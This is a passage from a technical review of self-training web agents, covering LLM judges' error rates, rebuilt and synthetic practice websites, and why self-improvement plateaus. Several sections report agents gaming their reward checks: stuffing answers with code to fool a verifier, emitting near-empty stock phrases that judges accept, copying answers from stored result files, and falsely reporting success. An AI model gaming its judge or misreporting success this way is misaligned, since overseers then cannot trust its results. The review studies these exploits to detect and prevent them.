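| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | about 70% | about 22% |
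| WebJudge (o4-mini) | about 80% | about 29% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | about 99% | about 62% |

The drop comes partly from the agent's lower success rate and partly from the judges, which passed a larger share of failures on the second set. About 70% of the attempts that WebJudge accepted there were failures, so an agent trained on them would mostly have been imitating failures. That would still have been better than training on the unfiltered attempts, 84% of which were failures.

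### When the agent trains against the judge

As the agent's failures change during training, f can change too. The average reward that training raises is

Ĵ = ps + (1 − p)f

The agent can increase its average reward by succeeding more often or by failing in ways that the judge accepts more often. If the agent succeeds on 10% of attempts (p = 0.1), and the judge accepts 90% of successes (s = 0.9) and 10% of failures (f = 0.1), the average reward is 0.18. Doubling p to 0.2 raises it to about 0.26, and so does raising f to 0.19 instead. The two changes look the same on a plot of the reward. The effect of a rise in f is proportional to 1 − p, so the same rise adds nine times as much reward for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time as for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

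If the judge passed every failure with the same probability f and every success with the same probability s, the agent couldn't change f, and the judge's errors would only weaken the training signal, scaling it by s − f. Systematic errors are dangerous because the agent can learn to fail in ways the judge passes.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned to get wrong answers past its verifier on tasks in simulated phone apps. The verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference written by people. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to compare free text. In search tasks only the final answer counts, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the language model. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed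 the language model and led it to pass wrong answers. Adding a check on the answer's style stopped this in later runs.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more complete failure on reasoning questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answer and only had to compare the response with it. In one training run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a stock phrase announcing that a solution would follow, and the judge kept rewarding them. Other judges had the same weakness. GPT-4o accepted a single punctuation mark as correct on up to 35% of the questions in one test set, and some large open models accepted a stock opening phrase on 60 to 90%.

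A judge may have many such flaws, and a policy won't necessarily find them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They trained a small model on maths problems with GRPO, using seven different judges. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of empty answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. They call the product of these two rates exposure. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind of answer it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That kind was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs.

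Both rates matter because GRPO can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge rewards it. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time. This is consistent with GRPO giving a large advantage to an attempt that is the only one in its group to pass.

Lyu and colleagues made exploitation much more likely in these runs by planting empty answers in the model's fine-tuning data. They did this because the untouched model gave an empty answer in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Three control runs without the planted answers showed no exploitation in 300 training steps.

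A web agent may not need help to find a loophole in its judge. PAE's 7B agent often invented answers even before self-training, and judges often believe what an agent reports. Training can therefore reward false reports of success from the start, which makes them an obvious first loophole. They became rarer in PAE, however, where the judge was warned about them. The clearest sign so far of an agent exploiting its judge on live websites comes from the *OpenWebRL* run with an untrained 8B judge.

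Developers can also overestimate a judge's accuracy if they measure it on the examples they used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that improve prompts for contract and code review, without web tasks or weight training. A judge that scored code from 1 to 5 matched the reference score exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. People had scored only the 15 tuning directories, and a model adjusted to match their scores had labelled the rest, so label errors may explain some of the drop.

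### Retraining, voting and fixed rules

If f rises because the agent has moved on to failures the judge has never seen, the natural remedy is to label some of the agent's current attempts and retrain the judge on them. The nearest test is by Zhao and colleagues, on reasoning tasks. They took 20,000 responses from GPT-4o mini, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, including phrases that had not appeared in the new examples. The 7B version still agreed with people about ordinary answers as closely as before.

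This is good evidence that a judge can learn to reject a known kind of trick. It is weaker evidence that the judge would hold up against a policy that keeps changing, because the new examples came from another model and the judge was retrained only once.

Training a judge without such examples can make it easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges, one of which had extra training as a verifier. The judge with extra training was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the empty answers on more than 60% of problems. On hard problems, the policy exploited this judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one. WebJudge-7B performed well on web agents it hadn't seen, but those agents had not trained against it.

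Voting protects against errors that vary from one verdict to the next. Suppose a judge has a 67% chance of accepting an empty answer each time, independently. Requiring all four of four verdicts to accept lets the answer through 20% of the time, but a majority vote of five lets it through 80% of the time, which is worse than asking once. If the judge accepts the answer every time, no voting rule helps. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting did not reliably protect their judges and sometimes increased the errors. The unanimous vote in *ZeroGUI* did better, but the attempts it was used on contained the ordinary errors of software agents rather than a trick that the judge consistently accepted.

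An agent can't persuade a fixed rule to pass a failed attempt. On 450 labelled attempts in the simulated phone apps, Froger and colleagues measured 99% precision for their verifier with exact checks and 53% for a language model judging alone. *OpenComputer* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap for desktop software, where hard-coded checks matched people's verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks and a language model matched them on 95. The language model did especially badly when the evidence had scrolled out of view in a terminal window. *VeriCUA* (2026) uses a compromise between the two, in which a model inspects the machine itself after the attempt instead of relying on recorded screenshots.

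On the web, the rules in *AgentRewardBench* were also more precise than the prompted judges, but they missed 44% of the successes. Someone also has to write the rules for every task. PAE tried to have Claude write them, but this failed.

A loop can also use rules only to overrule the judge's approvals. In Wahi's system, a mechanical check can reject a change the model approved, but the model can't reverse a check's rejection. The checks intervened 13 times in about fifty iterations. There was no comparison run without them, so the count doesn't show how much they improved the result. Blocking one exploit by rule may also just lead to another. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one kind of empty answer. Each time, the policy exploited a different kind, which their exposure measure predicted correctly in three of the four runs.

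Wahi also plants test cases that agents can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is a warning sign. The idea came from a badly written test case that exposed agents copying answers from stored result files. The system had scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, but it scored 68.1% once the agents could no longer access the files. A web loop could similarly include a few tasks known to be impossible on the site. Any pass the judge gave on these tasks would be false, so a rising pass rate on them would be an early sign that f was growing.

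## Can the practice move off the live web?

A program can reliably verify a booking only if it can read the site's database, and on a live site only the owner can do that. Researchers have therefore begun to rebuild websites on their own machines, with databases they control, and to let agents practise there. This also avoids other problems of live practice, some of which affect people outside the experiment.

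### What goes wrong on live sites

An agent that learns by trial and error on live sites might order goods, message strangers or post nonsense on a forum by mistake. In *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 carries out tasks on live sites so that smaller models can imitate it, while another model plays the user. A filter checks each question GPT-5.4 asks the simulated user and ends the attempt if the answer could lead to a login, a payment, a message, a public post or a final booking.

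The filter protects other people, but it removes these steps from the training data, so the smaller models have no examples of what follows a successful login or purchase. The group's earlier model, Fara-7B, was trained only on the open web and completed 18.8% of tasks in simulated versions of email, a calendar and four other services. Its successor, which was trained in those simulated services, completed 71.8%.

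Many sites also block automated visitors. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to open 12 pages on five well-known sites in a fresh browser session. Four pages, on Apartments.com and the music site Discogs, returned errors or access challenges, and four on LinkedIn led to login or public landing pages. If this happens during training, the attempt usually counts as a failure, although the agent did nothing wrong. The same problem distorts tests. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 23 failed attempts on AssistantBench, an open-web test, and traces five to broken tasks, with causes such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls.

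A live site can't return to an earlier state either. GRPO compares attempts with one another, which is fair only if they all start from the same state. If the first of eight attempts buys the last kettle in stock, the other seven will fail however well the agent behaves.

Practice on the live web is also slow. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) cut the time per action from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds by serving pages locally and skipping animations.

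*WebGym* still uses live sites, with nearly 300,000 tasks. *WebGym* argues that real sites are too varied and change too often for small or artificial task collections to prepare an agent for them. Anyone who trains agents on copies therefore has to show that the skills carry over to live sites.

### Rebuilding a site with its database

VeriEnv, which Chae, Park and Ritter present in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, rebuilds websites automatically. A coding agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a site and writes the pages, the server code and a database filled with invented records. It also writes a software library that lets a program query the database directly, and scripts that start the site and restore its original state.

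The coding agent then opens its own site in a browser, compares it with the screenshots, writes bug reports and fixes the bugs. In a copy of the CVS pharmacy site, it found that whole sections of the home page were missing and that the site did not keep track of who had signed in, so the order history never appeared.

Rebuilding a site and generating its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. Chae and colleagues report 149 rebuilt sites with 7,400 tasks, about 50 per site. They use a different total when counting failures: 39 of 136 sites could not be built successfully, and the agents trained on the other 97. The most common causes of failure were missing start-up scripts and failed task generation. Some sites also clashed because more than 100 shared one server, which better hosting would fix.

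### From an apartment listing to a reward

A language model uses the library to write the tasks, and each task comes with a short validation program. In one example, the agent has to sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum monthly price of the first one. The validation program uses the library to find the cheapest listing in Columbus and returns its name and price.

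If this program fails or finds no listing, the task is invalid. Otherwise, its output becomes the answer key, so the agent's final answer must contain "Reed-Hill Apartments". Claude had to guess the right results when it wrote checks for PAE, but VeriEnv's task writer can look them up.

The agent attempts the task in the browser, without access to the library. A program then compares the agent's answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Chae and colleagues use these rewards to train the agent by rejection fine-tuning.

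The validation program queries the database instead of using the pages, so it can miss broken page features. For example, it can confirm that a cheapest apartment exists even if the sort button doesn't work. Human testers did find such faults, with search working properly in 81% of cases and filters in 88%.

### How reliable are the rewards?

Chae and colleagues describe their rewards as deterministic, meaning the same result always gets the same verdict, but a deterministic check can still be consistently wrong. Four graduate students examined a sample of 30 tasks and their sites, with two students rating each one. They judged 90% of the tasks feasible but only 76% of the checks correct. Because the sample is small, the true share of correct checks could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to almost 90%.

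The most common cause was the database reset. Some reset scripts refilled the database with new random records, so the right answer changed while the answer key stayed the same. The apartment task may be an example, because elsewhere in the paper the same question has a different answer, The Charles at Bexley at $2,938 a month. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the validation programs reliably detects and fixes such errors. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which also trains agents on copies of websites, describes a system that prevents them by restoring the database from a read-only snapshot before every attempt.

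In the earlier formula, an outdated answer key mostly lowers s, the share of successes that pass. Under rejection fine-tuning, this wastes attempts but doesn't teach the agent anything false. Checks that accept failures, and so raise f, are more harmful, and some of VeriEnv's checks look easy to satisfy. The 30 examples in the paper's appendix all compare text, and an agent could pass at least two of them without opening the site. In one, the agent must sign in to an electronics shop, save two products and report how many items it has saved, but the check requires only the answer "2", which the agent could infer from the task. Another task asks for the price of a bag of basmati rice, but the check, as printed, requires only the product's name.

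Checking the database is stricter. For tasks that change data, Awadallah and colleagues compare the database row by row before and after the attempt, and a model checks that the intended change was made and nothing else changed. A model still decides the verdict, but it is given the exact changes instead of having to infer them from screenshots.

Established benchmarks have the same problems. In the audit that covered AssistantBench, 21.7% of the attempts recorded as failures on WebArena's answer-matching tasks were successes. The figure was 14.0% on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark that checks the state of the machine but can miss valid alternative solutions. The auditors found no errors among 24 verdicts from WorkArena, which checks the state of business software.

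Outside tests of VeriEnv's copied websites were less favourable than the students' ratings. Xie and colleagues planned 33 tests on five of the copies, run offline, and 21 passed. The Apartments.com copy passed four of six. Part of the difference arises because Xie and colleagues counted missing or blocked functions as failures, while the students could mark a missing function as not applicable. Of the 28 tests that ran, 75% passed. Sites from Xie and colleagues' own collection passed 29 of the 33 tests, but Xie and colleagues were testing a competitor. VeriEnv's copy of LinkedIn did better than theirs.

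The model that builds a site shouldn't be the only one to inspect it. In WebAnything, one model builds and checks a site, then a separate model that can't edit the code inspects it. In 39 of the 219 pairs of reports where the builder's own check had passed, the inspector found a defect that the evidence supports, although the two reports didn't always cover exactly the same version of the site. For one site, the builder had reported no broken images, but the inspector found some on three pages. VeriEnv's coding agent tests its own sites, so similar errors could go unnoticed.

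### Did practice on copies help on other sites?

Chae and colleagues trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and excluded any practice site that appeared in the tests:

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.88% | 13.94% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.03% | 12.73% |
| Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web | 13.18% | 20.45% |
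| Llama-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web | 11.36% | 24.55% |

On WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, this amounts to 10 more successes for Qwen and 16 more for Llama. The paper's text gives Llama's gain as 9.09 points, which would be 15 tasks rather than the 16 in its table. The Online-Mind2Web figures cover 220 of the 300 tasks, because the researchers left out tasks on sites that block agents. These figures depend on the judgement of a model, WebJudge-7B, but both agents also improved on WebArena-Lite.

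The scores remain low, and the improvement was uneven. Qwen's success rate on Online-Mind2Web rose from 9.4% to 23.5% on medium-difficulty tasks but fell from 11.6% to 7.0% on hard ones.

The researchers also trained the same models on ADP, a combination of existing agent datasets. On Online-Mind2Web, Llama reached 24.09% with ADP, only one task behind the version that had practised on copies. Chae and colleagues suspect ADP helped there because it includes data similar to the test. On WebArena-Lite, where they expect less overlap, Llama scored 9.09% with ADP. Qwen got worse on both tests with ADP, which they attribute partly to the dataset's mixed action formats. Practice on copies was the more consistent method, but its lead was not always meaningful.

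Performance also generally rose as Chae and colleagues added more practice sites. This suggests that variety matters, but adding sites also adds training examples, so the trend doesn't separate the two effects.

### Several rounds on one site

In the experiment closest to the loops in earlier sections, Chae and colleagues rebuilt sites from WebArena and trained an agent on one copy at a time, over several rounds. The WebArena originals stood in for real services, and the agent had no access to them during training. For comparison, the researchers trained another agent with PAE on the originals.

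The agent trained on copies kept improving from the base model to the later rounds on all three kinds of site. Its gains were larger and steadier than PAE's, especially on the shop and the content management system.

Chae and colleagues credit the checkable tasks. They argue that PAE's tasks often have several plausible answers, so the judge can accept information that looks relevant even when the agent missed the recipe it was supposed to find. This explanation is plausible, but the two methods differ in the tasks, the judge and the site at once. Running the same tasks on the same copies, with a model judging success instead of the programmed check, would show how much the reward contributes.

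The result shows that an imperfect copy can be useful for more than one round. The runs covered only the first few rounds, so they don't establish that fixed checks prevent a plateau.

### Sites with no original

A practice site can be invented rather than copied from a real one. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model invent 500 sites of six kinds, such as shops, banks and schools. Only 48.6% of the tasks on the raw sites were feasible, and each site had 12.4 defects on average. For example, a product might cost $49 in the list and $59 on its own page, or its add-to-cart button might not respond.

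Simple automatic checks for faults such as dead links raised the share of feasible tasks only to 53.2%, because many defects appear only when someone follows a whole task through. Zhang and colleagues therefore used several model-based checkers to look for different kinds of defect. One traces the steps of each task to check whether it can be finished. After repairs, 94.8% of the tasks were feasible, and people completed 91.4%.

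They then trained a very small agent, with fewer than 10 million parameters, using PPO, the reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives. They tested it on existing benchmarks:

| Practice | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward for success only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

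WebShop is a simulated shop, and MiniWoB++ is a set of small browser exercises. Repairing the sites seems to help considerably on both. On the WebArena subset, the first two rows differ by about four tasks out of 180, which could easily be chance. Rewarding progress helped on all three, but it is possible only because the program can read the database during the attempt. None of the three uses live websites.

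Kar and colleagues trained their agent on synthetic websites and tested it on live ones. They had Anthropic's Claude Code build thousands of small sites and used 2,560 of them, with 44,227 tasks, for training. The sites have no server or database and store details such as the contents of a shopping cart in the browser. They can be reset, and practicing on them harms nobody. The agent still trains on a model's opinion, because GPT-4o judges its attempts, but GPT-4o's verdicts matched people's 88% of the time.

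Their 8-billion-parameter agent improved from 28.6% to 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web. This benchmark favours the method somewhat, because the researchers chose the skills to practise by analysing a larger model's attempts at the benchmark's tasks. But the gains were similar on two other live benchmarks, at 10.1 points on DeepShop and 11.7 on WebTailBench. Not all of the improvement came from the generated sites, because the agent had imitated a larger model's successful attempts on real sites before reinforcement learning.

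Practising on generated sites worked about as well as practising on recordings of real ones. Kar and colleagues also recorded the traffic of real sites and replayed it offline, which preserves every detail but limits the agent to what was recorded. Agents that practised on generated sites scored 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 35.3% for those that practised on recordings. On DeepShop, agents that practised on recordings scored slightly higher, at 35.8% compared with 34.2%. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that their generated sites don't reproduce everything about real ones. The generated tasks were also much easier, since the untrained model completed 56.9% of them and an average of 24.8% on the live benchmarks.

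Some researchers go further and have a model generate each page instead of running a site in code. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) notes that this only approximates steps such as payment.

### From the copy to the original

Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites than for robots, provided that the copy reproduces how the site works. The most direct test comes from Awadallah and colleagues. They built copies of four sites from the WebVoyager benchmark, trained Qwen3.5-9B on attempts made there and tested it on the live originals:

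| Live site | Without practice on copies | With practice on copies |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The agent improved on all four live sites, even though they had advertisements, delays and layouts that the copies lacked. This is good evidence that practice on a copy can help on the original. It is weaker evidence that the copies need to resemble those particular sites. The comparison model had trained on only a small amount of data from other sites, so some of the ten-point gain may come from more practice of any kind. A comparison with a model trained on the same number of attempts on unrelated copies would settle this.

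The test also doesn't show that an agent can improve this way through its own attempts, because the smaller model imitated attempts made by GPT-5.4. People were also more involved in building the copies than they were in VeriEnv. They recorded themselves using each kind of site and reviewed the coding agent's work, typically over three to five rounds.

Xie and colleagues compared their copied sites with VeriEnv's as sources of training data. They trained one Qwen3.5-9B agent on about 660 attempts from their own sites and another on about 660 from VeriEnv's, then tested both on 189 long web tasks. The average score for partial completion was 10.4% with their data and 6.4% with VeriEnv's. The first agent fully completed only one task and the second completed none, so the result is weak evidence of which copies would produce a useful agent.

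Building a copy still depends on access to the original. In records of 85 sites that Xie and colleagues tried to rebuild, the source site blocked the process in 15 cases, and six attempts failed outright. A copy also becomes outdated when the original changes, and Xie and colleagues haven't tested how to keep copies current. They add that public access to a page doesn't necessarily give anyone permission to reproduce its text, images and branding, which may limit how widely researchers can share the copies.

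## Why do the gains level off?

The agents that practised on VeriEnv's copied sites were still improving when their runs ended, but those runs covered only a few rounds. In other web experiments, progress stopped after the first round.

### Two plateaus on the web

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, attempted all 812 WebArena tasks. The researchers used no success labels for training. They discarded attempts in which the model gave up, answered "N/A" or ran into an error, and trained the model to imitate the rest. They then repeated the procedure with the trained model.

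The original model completed 58 tasks (7.1%). The agent completed 72 (8.9%) after the first round and 68 (8.4%) after the second. These scores are very low. For comparison, a program that answers "N/A" to every task passes 4.7% of them.

A difference of four tasks could easily be chance, but the training data clearly got worse. In the first round, the filter kept 58 attempts, of which 25 were real successes. In the second, it kept 131, of which only 33 were real successes. The filter mostly catches failures that the agent reports, and the first round trained the agent on attempts without such reports, which probably made it less likely to report failure. Part of the increase in kept attempts came from Patel and colleagues falling back on the original model's attempt at a task when the filter rejected the trained model's.

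They also sorted the tasks into 136 kinds and counted the kinds in which the agent succeeded at least once. The count rose from 21 to 26 in the first round, as the agent gained nine kinds and lost four. It fell to 23 in the second round. For example, the agent learned to measure walking distances but could no longer report the cost of a user's latest order.

A stronger agent levelled off in the same way. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebEvolver*, start from the observation that self-training web agents stagnate. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, as both agent and judge on 1,516 practice tasks, and each round added the new successes to the training data. GPT-4o scored the final tests on live websites:

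| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (473 tasks) | 33.0% | 38.7% | 38.2% | 38.7% |
| Mind2Web-Live (53 tasks) | 18.9% | 15.1% | 17.0% | 17.0% |

All of the agent's improvement on WebVoyager came in the first round, and it did not improve on Mind2Web-Live. Fang and colleagues attribute the early gain to the agent learning the required output format and becoming familiar with the tasks. They think the later attempts were too similar to the earlier ones to add much.

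Although the average stayed flat, scores on individual sites changed a lot. Between the first and second rounds, the score on Hugging Face rose from 23% to 41%, while that on the recipe site Allrecipes fell from 56% to 40%. Each site has only about 40 tasks, so some of this is noise, but the agent may also have lost some skills while it gained others.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which concerns training loops outside the web, notes that a plateau can also mean the evaluation is no longer informative. That is unlikely here, because an agent that scores 39% has plenty of room to improve. Some web agents also keep improving for longer. WebRL's success rate rose overall across eight rounds, but WebRL received new tasks in every round, while Fang and colleagues' agent kept practising the same ones.

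### Tasks that the agent never solves

Rejection fine-tuning can only copy successes. If the agent completes a task with probability p and makes K attempts, the chance that the task adds anything to the training data is

1 − (1 − p)^K

In the invented example below, the agent attempts each of ten tasks eight times per round, and the judge makes no mistakes. After each round, training cuts the agent's failure rate by four fifths on every task where at least one attempt succeeded and leaves it unchanged on the others.

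| Task | Success rate at start | Chance of a success in 8 attempts | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | >99% | 98% | >99% | >99% |
| 2 | 80% | >99% | 96% | 99% | >99% |
| 3 | 60% | >99% | 92% | 98% | >99% |
| 4 | 50% | >99% | 90% | 98% | >99% |
| 5 | 30% | 94% | 86% | 97% | >99% |
| 6 | 10% | 57% | 82% | 96% | >99% |
| 7 | 2% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
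| 8, 9 and 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **32.2%** | | **54.6%** | **59.1%** | **60.0%** |

The average rises by 22.4 points, then 4.5, then 0.9. By the end, the agent nearly always completes six of the tasks, so it learns very little from further successes on them. The other four produce no data. With 100 attempts, the agent would have an 87% chance of completing task 7 at least once, but no number of attempts would help with the last three. GRPO also learns little or nothing from tasks that the agent nearly always completes or always fails.

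Real tasks can share skills, so an agent that learns to use a sort menu in one task may then complete another that it had always failed. Patel and colleagues' agent did complete new kinds of task, but there were so few attempts at each that we can't tell whether the original model would sometimes have completed them too.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this with many more attempts, though with an agent that used a search tool rather than a browser. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 200 questions, then gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each test question. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the original model answered 77 correctly at least once. The trained model answered 81, including five that the original never got right, but it missed one that the original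 had answered.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent something new. The evidence is weak, because an agent with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly fails all 64 attempts about half the time. On maths questions, which weren't part of the training, the trained model solved three new questions but no longer solved three others.

The trained agent differs more clearly from a copy of the model that imitated expert solutions to the same 200 questions. That copy could answer only 73 of the 100. The agent answered nine that the copy never did, and the copy answered one that the agent never did. But the expert solutions came from human annotations, so this doesn't test rejection fine-tuning, where the agent imitates itself.

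### The gap between checking and solving

PAE relies on models being better at recognising a completed task than at completing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a number. For rejection fine-tuning, their generation-verification gap is the success rate among the attempts that the judge passes, minus the success rate among all attempts. For a single task, with s and f again standing for the shares of successes and failures that the judge passes, this gives

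gap = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) − p = p(1 − p)(s − f) / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If training reproduced the passed attempts perfectly, the agent's success rate in the next round would equal the share of passed attempts that actually succeeded. Imperfect training usually yields a smaller gain. The possible gain is zero if the agent always fails, if it always succeeds, or if the judge passes failures as often as successes.

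With perfect training, each round multiplies the odds of success by s/f, where s and f are the shares of successes and failures that the judge passes. An agent that starts at 30%, with a judge that passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures, would reach 79%, then 97%, then over 99%. Even a poor judge would get it there eventually, as long as s stayed above f. So if an agent levels off at 39%, either it never completes many of the tasks, its judge can't distinguish the remaining failures from successes, or training doesn't teach it the behaviour the judge selects. The judging problem is especially likely when one model both acts and judges, because the mistakes that remain are the ones it fails to detect.

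In experiments on maths problems, Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's size. The model's answers also became less varied. When one model solved the problems and another checked the answers, the gap was larger with a more capable checker and smaller with a more capable solver. An agent that improves while its judge stays the same should therefore gain less and less.

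Patel and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this measurement on the web. Filtering raised the share of successes by 36 points in the first round (from 7% to 43%) and by about 16 in the second, but the agent gained less than two points from the first round's increase. The filter had at most one or two attempts per task to choose from, so it mainly selected tasks rather than the best of several attempts. Many of the successes it kept were probably on tasks the agent could already do.

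Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how such a gap closes over time. They measure a model's uncertainty about its answers, where lower is better. U_s is its uncertainty when it simply answers, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects after checking several. The gap is G = U_s − U_v. They assume that both uncertainties fall faster when the gap is larger. Leaving out a constant that allows a small gap to remain, this gives

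dU_s/dt = −αkG and dU_v/dt = −βkG, with α > β

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −k(α − β)G, so the gap shrinks exponentially:

G(t) = G₀ · e^(−k(α − β)t)

The solver's total improvement over all time is αG₀/(α − β). If the checker never improves (β = 0), this equals G₀, so the solver rises to the checker's starting level and stops. If the checker improves half as fast as the solver, the total is 2G₀. If each round closes half of the remaining gap, the first round brings half of the total improvement and the second a quarter.

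Sun and colleagues tested this mainly on maths problems. For a small model called Phi-4-mini, exponential curves closely fitted the data from ten rounds of training, and accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 30% to 45%. The close fit is only modest support, because training directly reduces the uncertainty they measure, and many curves that level off look roughly exponential over ten points.

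They also replaced some of the model's selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. This should raise the limit on the small model's gains if the outside answers are better than its own selections. With this change, Llama-3.2-3B's score rose by 3.4 points on the competition problems. It fell by 0.8 points on easier school problems, where the outside answers were slightly less accurate than the model's own selections. Whether the outside answers came early or late made little difference.

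This suggests that a web agent that has stopped improving should start improving again with a better judge. Replacing the judge after the second round of Fang and colleagues' loop would test this directly.

Agents that store notes instead of changing their weights also seem to gain less when they start out stronger. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested such methods on web tasks with GPT-5-mini and found few consistent gains. Without stored notes, the GPT-5-mini agent scored 55.3%, about the same as the 53.9% that earlier work reported with notes.

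### Practising on predicted pages

Fang and colleagues try to get past the plateau with a second model, which they call a world model. It starts as another copy of Llama-3.3-70B and learns from the agent's own trajectories. Given the current page and an action, it predicts the text of the next page.

This model has two uses. The first is imagined practice. The agent starts from a real page and acts, the world model generates the next page, and the two alternate for up to seven steps. The agent practices only on tasks it failed in ordinary self-training, which are the ones rejection fine-tuning can't learn from. A judge keeps the imagined attempts that appear successful, and the agent trains on these and its real successes from the first round.

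The second use is look-ahead on real websites. The agent suggests up to three actions, the world model predicts where each would lead, and GPT-4o rates the results. The agent then takes the action with the highest rating.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training, round 1 | 38.7% | 15.1% |
| With synthetic attempts made without a world model | 39.0% | 18.9% |
| With practice on predicted pages | 42.5% | 22.6% |
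| The same agent, looking one step ahead | 46.2% | 28.3% |
| The same agent, looking two steps ahead | 51.4% | 24.5% |

Fang and colleagues report a 10% gain over earlier self-training. Practice on predicted pages adds 3.8 points on WebVoyager, a relative gain of about 10%. Looking two steps ahead adds another 8.9 points, but it doesn't change the agent's weights and requires GPT-4o at every step. GPT-4o also scored the tests, so look-ahead may partly have steered the agent towards results that GPT-4o scores highly.

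The gain from training is harder to dismiss, because synthetic attempts made without a world model brought almost no improvement on WebVoyager. But Fang and colleagues trained only one agent on predicted pages. Its score rose after this one extra step, and we don't know whether further rounds would have kept helping.

A model may be able to learn about websites from pages generated by a copy of itself. The best argument for this is that a language model contains information about websites that it doesn't use when it acts. For example, when the agent clicked GitHub's sort menu in a simulated attempt, the world model correctly listed options such as "best match" and "most stars", although its training trajectories never included that click. Practice can train the agent to use such information to choose the right action.

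The predictions soon become unreliable, however. GPT-4o gave the predicted pages an average quality score of 73% one step ahead, 52% two steps ahead and 45% three steps ahead. Fang and colleagues consider invented details mostly harmless, since the agent is learning which actions to take and not what the pages contain. This is reasonable for a made-up product name but less convincing for a made-up filter or button, because the agent then practises using something the real site doesn't have. Some of the failed tasks may also be impossible on the real site, yet the agent can complete them on an imagined one.

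A useful comparison would be to give the agent more real attempts at the same failed tasks. If the gain were the same, it would come from extra practice on hard tasks and not from the predictions.

### Does the loop produce anything left to learn?

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It argues that a loop can keep producing new tasks and solutions without giving the model anything new to learn. An example on the web would be a thousand product searches that differ only in the product.

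To measure what there is to learn, they use a quantity called epiplexity. They train a model on the loop's data and record how surprising each token is when the model first meets it, and again when training is over. Epiplexity is roughly the sum of the differences:

S ≈ Σᵢ ( log 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(zᵢ) )

Here zᵢ is a token, Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on that token, and P_M is the trained model. Random digits score low because they stay unpredictable even after training, and a repeated sentence scores low because the model soon learns to predict it. Data with patterns that take longer to learn scores high. The score depends on the model, since a small model may be unable to learn a pattern that a large one can.

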